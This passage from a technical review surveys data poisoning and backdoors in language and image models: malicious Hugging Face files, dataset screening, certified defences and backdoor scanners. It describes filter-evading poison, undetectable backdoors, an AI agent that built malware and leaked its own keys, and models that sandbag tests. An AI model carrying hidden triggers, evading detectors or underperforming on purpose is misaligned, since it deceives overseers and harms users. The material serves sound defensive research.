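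Many such warnings are probably false alarms. Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless files, and it flagged 177. All 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe were harmless. The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, follows how a file uses each function instead of only checking the function's name. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Scanners also miss unsafe models. In an earlier scan of over 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that could run arbitrary code, 1,347 of which Hugging Face had not marked as unsafe.

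A narrower search, reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), found far fewer. It scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 for malicious files in GGUF, the usual format for quantized models, and found five, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two had a Windows program for remote control of the victim's computer attached after the weights, in a part of the file which loaders don't read. The attacker later changed these two models' chat templates so that the models would ask the user to run a command that started the program. In the other three, a phrase in the user's message made the template insert a hidden instruction for a coding agent to download and run a script. None of this required changing the weights. The safetensors format would not have allowed the attached program, but its models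 also have chat templates, in a separate file.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report by KIberblick, found that one of the files was still available that day from Ollama, another source of models. KIberblick recognised the file by its SHA-256 digest without having to download it.

Another attack that month relied on Python files that accompanied a fake model and ran as soon as a user loaded it with permission to run custom code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog traced the campaign to an AI agent, which had tested the malware on its own machine and published its own passwords. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

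All these cases involve code or templates. They provide little evidence of how many models on public hubs have backdoors in their weights, because the scanners don't test for such backdoors.

### A correctly signed model trained on poisoned data

Suppose the company's base model comes from a careful and honest publisher whose web crawl picked up 250 poisoned documents, which planted a backdoor in the model. The publisher recorded the crawl and signed the model and every claim about it correctly. The table shows how the checks would turn out.

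| Check | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and file digests | Pass | The expected publisher signed these exact files, and nobody has changed them |
| File format and malware scan | Pass | The weights are in Safetensors, and the folder contains no code |
| Build provenance | Pass | The record truthfully names the crawl, the code and the settings |
| Proof of training | Pass | The publisher did train on the declared data, poison included |
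| Signed benchmark score | Pass | The backdoor stays inactive without its trigger |
| Digests from the original compiler of a web list | Could have failed | If the poison came from pages that changed after listing, the publisher could have dropped them |
| Search of the bill of materials for known bad data | Could have failed | Only if someone had already reported the crawl or one of its sources |
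| Signed record of data screening | Could have failed | If the publisher had screened the data with a method that finds this poison |
| Backdoor test on the finished model | Could have failed | If the test happened to bring out the hidden behaviour |

Google, which helped to develop the OMS signing software, says that signing lets users trust a model, assuming the training infrastructure is not compromised. In this case the infrastructure was not compromised, but the data was poisoned. As well as a signature, the company should therefore ask the publisher for an account of how it screened the data and for digests of the documents or shards, in case someone identifies the poison later.

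## Screening data and limiting what bad examples can do

Data with complete records and valid signatures can still be poisoned, so somebody also has to examine the data itself. No screening method catches everything, and a few hundred poisoned documents that get through may be enough to create a backdoor, so a team may also want a training method that limits how much a few bad examples can change the model.

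### Cheap checks before expensive ones

The table lists the usual checks, roughly in order of cost. Each one leaves less data for the next to handle.

| Check | What the team does | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digests and schema | Compares files with the manifest; rejects records with missing fields or impossible values | Files that someone swapped; malformed or oversized inputs | Well-formed poison that was there from the start |
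| Duplicates and changes in a source | Removes repeated text; compares each source with its own history | One text posted many times; a website under new ownership | Varied texts spread thinly over many sites |
| Label agreement | Has a second person or model label a sample | Wrong labels in bulk | Clean-label poison; a few targeted mislabellings |
| Outlier tests | Measures how unusual each example is | Crude poison | Poison designed to look ordinary |
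| Tests with a trained model | Trains on the data, then examines how the model represents or uses each example | Many backdoor examples with a strong common feature | Rare or weak poison |

Comparing a source with its own history takes little effort. If a forum usually adds 50 pages between crawls and suddenly adds 900, someone should look at it even if every page passes the other filters. But an attacker who leaves one comment on each of several thousand sites would cause no such jump.

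Label checks are good at finding careless work but poor at finding careful sabotage. Suppose a contractor delivers 10,000 labelled examples, 50 of them deliberately wrong, and honest labellers disagree on 5% of examples. If a second person labels a random 500, the team should expect about 25 honest disagreements and two or three caused by the sabotage, a total that would look normal. The team would learn more by checking whether the disagreements cluster on one labeller, one category or inputs that share some odd feature.

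An outlier test scores each example by how unusual it is and drops the highest scorers. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) examines five common versions. One measures an example's distance from the average of its class, and another measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages. A third measures how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example. The last two measure how far the example lies outside the main directions of variation in the data and how far it is from its fifth-nearest neighbour. All five rely on the idea that poison must look different from clean data to have much effect.

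### Spectral signatures

A trigger of a few pixels hardly changes an image, so a test on raw images will probably miss it. It can be much more visible in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that a late layer computes before the network picks a class. The trigger alone is enough to predict the poisoned label, so training tends to amplify it there. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a procedure:

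1. Train a network on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. For each label, collect the representations of all examples with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these centred representations vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its position along that direction.
5. Remove the highest scorers from each label. The number to remove is 1.5 times the defender's upper limit on the number of poisoned examples.
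6. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

To see why step 3 finds the poison, suppose that 5% of the examples with some label are poisoned. Both groups have variance σ² in every direction, and their averages are 12σ apart. Along the line between the averages, the variance of the mixture is

σ² + 0.05 × 0.95 × (12σ)² ≈ 7.8σ²,

compared with σ² in every direction at right angles to it. Step 3 therefore picks this line. On it, the typical clean example lies about 0.6σ from the overall average and the typical poisoned one about 11.4σ, so the scores separate them easily.

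If only 0.01% of the examples are poisoned, the same gap adds 0.014σ² to the variance. Real representations vary more in some directions than in others, so step 3 would almost certainly pick a direction unrelated to the poison. The proof by Tran and colleagues requires the two groups' averages to be at least √(6/ε) × σ apart, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is now the largest variance within either group. The required gap is 11σ when 5% of the examples are poisoned and 245σ when 0.01% are. The method can work with smaller gaps, but the formula shows how quickly it weakens as poison gets rarer.

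The researchers tested the removal method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 mislabelled images with a trigger to one class. In the least successful of the tests they highlight, the method missed 57 of the 250, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. A network trained on clean data made the same mistake 1.2% of the time. In several other tests, no poisoned images remained. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

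The defender doesn't know which class is poisoned, so step 5 removes 375 images from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 discarded images are clean. That loss is acceptable for CIFAR-10, but removing as many examples from a rare class could leave none. The defender also needs a sensible upper limit on the amount of poison, and labels to group the examples by. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code, which attackers could backdoor reliably by poisoning 1% of the data. Pretraining text has no such labels, and 250 poisoned documents would be far less than 1% of it.

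### Influence estimates

Influence estimates address a different question: how would the model's answer to a certain input change if one training example had been missing? Retraining without each example in turn would answer it exactly, at an absurd cost. The usual approximation has four steps:

1. Take an input that the model gets wrong and compute the gradient g of its loss, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the error.
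2. Compute the same kind of gradient, g_z, for a training example z.
3. Compute H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how firmly the data as a whole holds the parameters in place.
4. Estimate the effect of removing z. With n training examples, the parameters would change by about H⁻¹g_z/n, and the loss on the chosen input by about gᵀH⁻¹g_z/n.

The examples whose removal would reduce the error most are the suspects.

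If a model learns only the average of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and its loss is half the squared error, the best parameter is 2 and H is 1. The gradient for the 10 is 2 − 10 = −8, so the estimated change from removing it is −8/5, which would lower the average from 2 to 0.4. The actual average without it is 0. For removing one of the zeros, the estimate is a rise to 2.4, and the actual average is 2.5. The estimates are rough because each number is a fifth of the data, but they correctly identify the 10 as the most influential number.

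The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, and that one example makes only a small difference. The first two assumptions fail for large networks, as Halder and colleagues showed in their work on general damage. For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so any practical method has to approximate it.

Step 1 is harder for a defender. Tran and colleagues point out that influence estimates don't directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model gets ordinary test inputs right. There is no error to trace until someone finds a triggered input. The method is therefore more useful for investigating a known fault than for routine screening.

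The effect of poisoning may be spread over hundreds of examples, each with a small influence. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering pairs of images and captions, argues that current filters are generally weak here because poisoned examples work together, while most filters judge each pair separately. A pair can look clean and still contribute to the attack.

### Why most flags are false alarms

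If a corpus contained a billion documents, 1,000 of them poisoned, a filter that caught 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones would be excellent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 900 | 100 |
| Clean documents | about 1,000,000 | about 999,000,000 |

Only 900 of roughly 1,000,900 flags are correct, or about one in 1,100. The filter is accurate, but clean documents outnumber poisoned ones by a million to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than there are poisoned documents.

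Reading every flagged document at one minute each would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. A reviewer who read 480 a day would see a poisoned document about once every two days and would then have to recognise it, but few people could stay alert under those conditions.

For pretraining data, deleting everything the filter flags is usually better. This removes 0.1% of the clean text, which a developer can normally spare, but someone should check what kind of text is being deleted, because the false alarms may fall mainly on program code or a minority dialect. Deletion also leaves the 100 documents that the filter missed. An attacker who knows the filter catches 90% of poisoned documents can compensate by planting ten times as many.

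Reviewers can do more if they look at flags by source instead of by document. A site with 50 clean pages should have 0.05 flags on average, so a site with 40 flags stands out. This is another use for the source field in the provenance record.

A second filter can also shorten the list. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, the documents flagged by both will be 810 poisoned ones and about 1,000 clean ones, so nearly half will be poisoned. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because poisoned text that reads naturally enough to pass one test of writing quality will probably pass another.

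### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Filters often look good in evaluations because the simulated attacker doesn't try to evade them. Koh and colleagues found that none of the existing attacks they tried got past their five outlier filters. They then designed three attacks to evade those filters, and all three succeeded. With 3% poisoned data, the error of a spam filter trained on Enron emails rose from 3% to 24%, and the error of a film-review classifier rose from 12% to 29%.

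The researchers placed poisoned examples close together so that they would pass a nearest-neighbour test as a small, normal-looking cluster. For less sensitive tests, such as distance from a class average, they searched for the most harmful examples that would still score below the cut-off. They also found that stronger regularisation, which discourages large model weights, can make the attack more effective, even though it might seem a natural defence.

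These experiments used simple linear classifiers and an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. Few real attackers know all of this, but the main lesson applies widely. A filter's detection rate on old attacks is a poor guide to how well it will catch an attacker who has studied it.

In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues used a "teacher" language model with a hidden preference for a subject such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The model wrote short answers to ordinary prompts, and the researchers removed every answer that mentioned the subject or detectably favoured it. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. The table compares how two filters handled this data and data from an older backdoor attack, whose examples contained the unusual word "BadMagick". Neither filter had any information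 about the attack it was screening for.

| Filter | Older backdoor caught | Phantom Transfer caught | Clean data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual word frequencies | 100% | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Language model as judge | 100% | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |

The filters flagged the new poison about as often as clean text, or less often, so they were no better than chance. When the researchers told the judging model exactly how the attack worked and which subject it favoured, it still caught at most 5.8% of the poison. False alarms would also be a serious problem at scale, because a 7.8% rate would wrongly flag 78 million of every billion clean documents.

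Having another model paraphrase every answer helped more, but unreliably. After training on the Reagan data with a random tenth removed, GPT-4.1 mini named Reagan as its favourite in 78% of answers. Paraphrasing cut this to 24%, while spectral signatures left it at 78%. For the United Kingdom, paraphrasing raised the figure from 36% to 52%.

Spectral signatures failed in tests where every example in the dataset was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The attack's success depends on the proportion of poisoned examples, which was not true of the backdoors of Souly and colleagues. In one experiment, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A stranger who posts on websites could hardly supply 40% of a fine-tuning set, but a data supplier could, as could the provider of the model that writes the answers. For data from those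 sources, choosing the supplier carefully matters more than filtering the data.

### Poison that shares no words with its effect

A team might also search its corpus for the behaviour it fears, such as a dangerous command or a suspicious phrase. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) showed that this search can find nothing even when the corpus is poisoned. They taught language models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, both random sequences of tokens, without putting either into the training data. The poisoned passages shared no run of words with the secret prompt or response, but the researchers optimised them so that training on them would push the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret itself.

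The models had 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the poison made up 0.003% of their training tokens. The researchers counted a response token as learned if it was among the model's 20 most likely choices. When responses were five tokens long, the 1.4-billion-parameter model learned all the tokens, the 360-million-parameter model learned 80% and the smallest model learned 20%. The rate expected by chance was about 0.04%. Further training on a billion clean tokens did not lower these figures. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change significantly.

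Bouaziz and colleagues wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, so they made no effort to disguise the poison, which reads as gibberish. An off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every poisoned passage as low quality. They say a perplexity filter would work too, but the evidence for this is weaker because they report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison and no figure for clean text. The passages also appeared repeatedly in the training set, so removing duplicates would have reduced the amount of poison.

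Ordinary cleaning would therefore stop this version of the attack. Fluent poison with the same effect would be much harder to stop, but Bouaziz and colleagues leave creating it to future work. Quality filters are a poor defence against fluent text, as Graf and colleagues found with their planted web comments. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also reports mixed results for CUBE, a filter that detects clusters in a model's representations.

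On current evidence, screening reliably removes poisoned examples that contain strange tokens, garbled text or heavy repetition, but it does little against fluent ones written by an attacker who knows the filters.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A certified defence doesn't try to find the poison. It is a training method with a proof that a stated amount of poison cannot change a given prediction. The best-known method for classifiers is partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation*:

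1. Compute a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every new input to all k models and return the class with the most votes.

An inserted example lands in exactly one part, so it can change only one model and that model's one vote. The proof assumes, as a worst case, that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of that vote.

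Suppose that 100 models vote 70 to 20 for "stop sign" over "speed limit", and the other ten votes go elsewhere. Each poisoned model can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which closes the gap by two. After 25 insertions, the vote is 45 to 45. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the class with the lower number. If "stop sign" has the lower number, it survives 25 insertions. If "speed limit" does, it wins the tie, so the guarantee covers only 24. In general, the number is

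⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the defender uses the rival that gives the smallest result.

Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one insertion, because the new version may land in a different part. The same vote therefore tolerates only 12 alterations. The guarantee also applies to data that is already poisoned. If the team's data contains up to 24 inserted examples, the clean data would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, but not because of the inserted examples.

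The parts must be completely separate. Levine and Feizi adapted a network design that adjusted each image using averages from the whole training set, so they had to compute the averages within each part instead. Otherwise, one poisoned image could have slightly changed every model. A quality classifier trained on the whole dataset and used to filter every part would also undermine the guarantee, because one poisoned example could affect what all the models learn from. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples and fixed the random seeds.

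### What the guarantee costs

The table shows results from Levine and Feizi on three standard image datasets. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which at least half of the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
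| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

The certified size cannot exceed half the number of models, so large guarantees require many models, which leaves each one with less training data. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, each one trains on about 200 images and is right only 35% of the time, so the votes are too scattered to certify much. An ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR-10, like the one Tran and colleagues used, is about 93% accurate.

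Training k models need not take k times as long as training one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used smaller models for smaller parts of the data. On 1.28 million reduced-size photographs from ImageNet, they trained 16 models in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. Classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds with the 16 models and 14 seconds with the large one. The loss of accuracy was much more serious than this slowdown. A single model chose the right one of 1,000 categories 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.9% for three models and 18.3% for 16.

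Voting can also help against more poisoned examples than the guarantee covers, because a real backdoor usually needs several examples to affect a model. With sixteen models, the guarantee covers at most eight insertions. Voting among them still cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 22.5% against 32 poisoned images with a large trigger, but only from 95.0% to 83.5% against 128 images.

If the attacker can change only labels, every model can learn general features from all the unlabelled images, and the guarantees are much better. Levine and Feizi certified predictions against 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 with 89.0% accuracy. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that one bad label controls a model's vote, and calculated how many labels an attacker would have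 to change in each part of the training data to control it. With this method, ten models on CIFAR-10 tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels, at the median, than 1,000 models did under the older analysis. The exact calculation applies to an idealised network with infinitely wide layers, so ordinary networks need a looser one.

Defences against inserted examples may have less room for improvement. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains somewhat larger guarantees by using each example to train several models, chosen by a fixed pattern. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on what any defence can achieve. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learning method is already within a constant factor of that limit.

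### Why the guarantee doesn't reach pretraining

To certify a language model against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, a developer would need at least 500 models, and that would be enough only if they all agreed. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens 500 ways gives each model 11.8 billion tokens. At about 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with around 600 million parameters. The developer would replace one 32-billion-parameter model with 500 of these small models and have to run them all for every token of output.

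Voting is also harder when models generate text, because they produce one token at a time and each token affects all the later ones. A guarantee for a single token therefore doesn't extend to the sentence. Votes can also split between harmless alternatives. If half of the models begin an answer with "You" and half with "To", the vote is too close to be secure, even though either opening would be fine.

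*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) deals with this by certifying two properties. Stability means that the poison cannot change the output. Validity means that it cannot produce a particular harmful output. In the earlier vote of 70 to 20, an attacker needs 25 or 26 models to change the result. To force a token that no model voted for, they need 35 or 36, because that token starts 70 votes behind instead of 50.

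With this method, Ghitu and Wicker certified an agent's choice of tools against changes to up to 0.5% of its training data. Splitting and voting also reduced the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The guarantees are the first of their kind for generated text, but they cover only post-training data, not poison already in a shared base model. Running many models at once is still slow, and Ghitu and Wicker's remedy is to fine-tune only part of each model, which weakens the guarantee.

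A company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples could realistically use this for a narrow, high-stakes decision, such as whether an agent may send a payment. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for pretraining a large language model.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy also limits the effect of single examples, although its purpose is to stop a model from revealing them. At each training step, the software caps the size of every example's gradient, sums the capped gradients and adds random noise. This produces one model instead of k, and the guarantee covers any behaviour, including generated text.

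Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small error term. The parameter ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget requires more noise. For m examples, the maximum factor is e^(mε).

Suppose that training on clean data would produce some bad behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Under differential privacy with an ε of 1, which counts as strong privacy, five poisoned examples could raise this probability to about 1.5%. Ten could multiply the original probability by 22,000, so the guarantee would no longer limit it at all. Keeping the probability to 1.5% with 250 poisoned documents would require an ε of 0.02, and the noise needed would usually ruin the model.

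Partition aggregation is the better choice for a classifier with plenty of data because it gives a definite answer for each prediction. Differential privacy suits a team better if they already need it to protect personal data. Its cap and noise may also weaken larger attacks in practice, but the team would have to measure that, because the proof covers only a handful of poisoned examples.

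## Testing a finished model for hidden behaviour

The imaginary company that downloads a base model can't screen the publisher's training data, so it has to test the model itself. Ordinary evaluation is of little use, because a backdoored model behaves normally until someone presents the trigger, and poisoned agents have matched clean ones on benchmarks. The company also can't try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings, and testing a million a second would take about a billion years.

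### What the tester has to work with

| What the tester has | What it permits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Trying suspected triggers; some searches for a forced output, if the service reports token probabilities | The tester cannot look inside the model |
| Weights | Trigger searches that use the model's gradients, attention or other internal activity | The search covers only the kinds of trigger it was designed for |
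| A clean reference model | Comparing weights or activations to see what later training changed | The reference may be poisoned too |
| Many similar models, known to be clean or backdoored | Training a classifier to tell them apart | It may fail on models trained in a different way |
| The training data | All the screening methods in the previous section | Few publishers release it |

The company has the base model's weights but no clean version to compare them with. After fine-tuning, it can compare its model with the original download, which might reveal a backdoor introduced by the contractor's examples but not one that was already in the download. Older methods also tend to need a set of clean example inputs, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021).

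### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers from 2019, set the pattern for many later searches. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, count it among the seminal defences. It works in four steps:

1. Pick one class and take a set of clean images from the others.
2. Use the model's gradients to find the smallest patch that makes it assign all these images to the chosen class.
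3. Repeat this for every class.
4. Compare the patches. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor that leads to it.

In a street-sign classifier, for example, a patch might need 300 pixels to make the model label every sign "yield" but only 15 to make it label every sign "speed limit", because the model has already learned to associate the attacker's small sticker with the speed-limit label. The method assumes that the trigger is small and looks the same on every image.

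Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually like pixels. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested defences on about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Three gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger and instead found strings that jailbreak the model. A much simpler method, ranking candidate strings by how often they caused the bad behaviour, found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. But this method requires the trigger to be among the candidates and the tester to know which behaviour to count.

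BAIT, a method by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. For example, a backdoor might make a model write "Click this link for more information". Training on the poisoned data makes each word in that sentence strongly predict the next, so if the tester adds "Click" after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and flags the model if some continuation has a suspiciously high probability across many prompts.

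Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on a collection of 125 models, including three that the testers could reach only through OpenAI's public service. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. BAIT can detect only backdoors that produce a fixed text, so it would not find one that makes a model write subtly insecure code.

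### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, presented a scanner from Microsoft that needs neither a reference model nor a list of candidate triggers. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Do this with 510 different sampling settings, so that it produces varied text, some of it from its training data.
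2. Find strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs sharply from its normal answer. Keep the ten best candidates.
4. Check whether any of the ten reliably causes a fixed output or at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

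The search doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it often sets off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that repeated a hateful sentence after the trigger and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

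The scanner's first three steps assume no knowledge of the attacker's target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner, but step 4 uses one scoring method for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. A backdoor that made an agent leak passwords might need a third method. In the fixed-output test, the five models that the scanner missed scored close to zero, so a low score does not show that a model is clean.

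The scanner also depends on the model leaking its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor triggered by a meaning, an obsession with Harry Potter, instead of a fixed string. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used one sampling setting, whereas Microsoft varied the settings, but a trigger that can take thousands of forms leaves few repeated strings for the scanner's second step to find. The secret prompts of Bouaziz and colleagues would be even harder to recover, because they never appear in the training data.

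Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and recommends using it as one defence among several. The tests covered only backdoors planted by fine-tuning. They did not measure how well a model memorises 250 poisoned documents among trillions of pretraining tokens, which is what matters for the company's base model.

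### Comparing internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input. The tester records activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, finds the direction that best separates the sets, and scores new inputs by their position along it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which probes detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were built from generic prompts that did not contain the trigger.

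Building such a probe doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the probe raises an alarm only when a triggered input arrives. This makes it more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for deciding whether to accept one. An attacker who knows the probe could train the backdoor to evade it.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) has a similar limitation, because the researchers already knew the triggers. In models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, they found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some features that detected the trigger didn't affect what the model did next, so finding one wouldn't necessarily let a defender switch off the backdoor.

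### Looking for backdoors in the weights

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise backdoored models. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, describes early methods that trained hundreds of clean and poisoned models, then trained a classifier to tell them apart by their outputs. A team in the TrojAI programme used the models' weights instead. It summarised each layer in a few numbers, such as the mean, the largest value and the singular values, and trained an ordinary classifier on them. This method is fast and needs no inputs, but it works less well on larger models, where a backdoor can be spread over many small changes to the weights.

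Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model makes the changes easier to see. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed the weights. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). The backdoors all did much the same thing, replacing one internet address with another. When the instructions described this redirection as intended, the reviewing model flagged only one of the 47. An attacker who could write the accompanying documentation might therefore be able to avoid detection.

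False-alarm rates can also depend on how the clean models were trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a weight test that caught every backdoor in the paper. But when the researchers fine-tuned clean models with a quarter of the usual learning rate, two of the models scored above the alarm threshold. Rescaling the weight changes removed these false alarms, and the test still caught all 50 backdoored models in that experiment. But for one of the three model families, the threshold is based on a single clean model.

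In its first trial, the scanner described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified all three backdoored models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. It also marked all five clean models as suspicious, so a buyer relying on it would have rejected all eight.

### The TrojAI programme

Most of these researchers looked for backdoors they had planted themselves, so they could adjust their methods to fit. TrojAI, which the US intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA started in 2019, gave the planting and the detecting to different teams. A test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Competing teams received some of these for practice and submitted their detectors as sealed programs. NIST ran the programs without internet access on models it had kept hidden, so the teams could not inspect those models by hand.

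The table compares the AUC of the weight statistics described above with the best reported trigger search in six of the rounds.

| What the models did | Hidden test models | Weight statistics | Trigger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found objects in images | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Moved through a simple game world | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Moved through a randomised game world | 296 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Recognised Android malware | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
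| Recognised botnet traffic | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Generated text | 12 | not reported | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues judge trigger search arguably the more successful approach, especially for larger models. The perfect score on text is limited evidence, because it comes from only 12 models and the largest language models in the whole programme had 9 billion parameters.

That result also came from backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The test team later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on backdoored language models whose triggers were less reliable. Performance varied widely and at worst was roughly equal to guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, less reliable triggers lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05. Since an attacker may need only one success in many tries, a detector's score on reliable backdoors could be misleading.

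False alarms were a problem throughout. Clean models learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and a trigger search can flag these "natural trojans" as attacks. Detectors also tended to work best on the round they were built for. Some that did well on one set of image classifiers did poorly on the next, and many were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate.

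Reese and colleagues also mention that tests of TrojAI methods on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because the detectors transferred poorly to unfamiliar models.

### One team hides, another looks

TrojAI tested programs that search for hidden behaviour, whereas in an auditing game people do the searching. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team prepared ten models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests, and a blue team tried to identify those models. This hidden behaviour differs from a planted trigger, but the tester's problem is similar.

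The game produced no detection rate because there was only one blue team, and it couldn't repeat the exercise once it knew the answers. Several techniques, including probes, looked promising afterwards, but the researchers already knew which models were underperforming when they tried them. They caution that these results are not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked in the blind game. The same caution applies to most of the detection rates for language models above.

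### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests might close some of these gaps, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that testing cannot detect some backdoors. Its two main results rest on different assumptions and cover different models.

The first result applies to any classifier, but it assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the tester can query the model but not inspect it. The attacker adds a check to the model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it answers as before. The tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. A tester with access to the weights might notice the added check.

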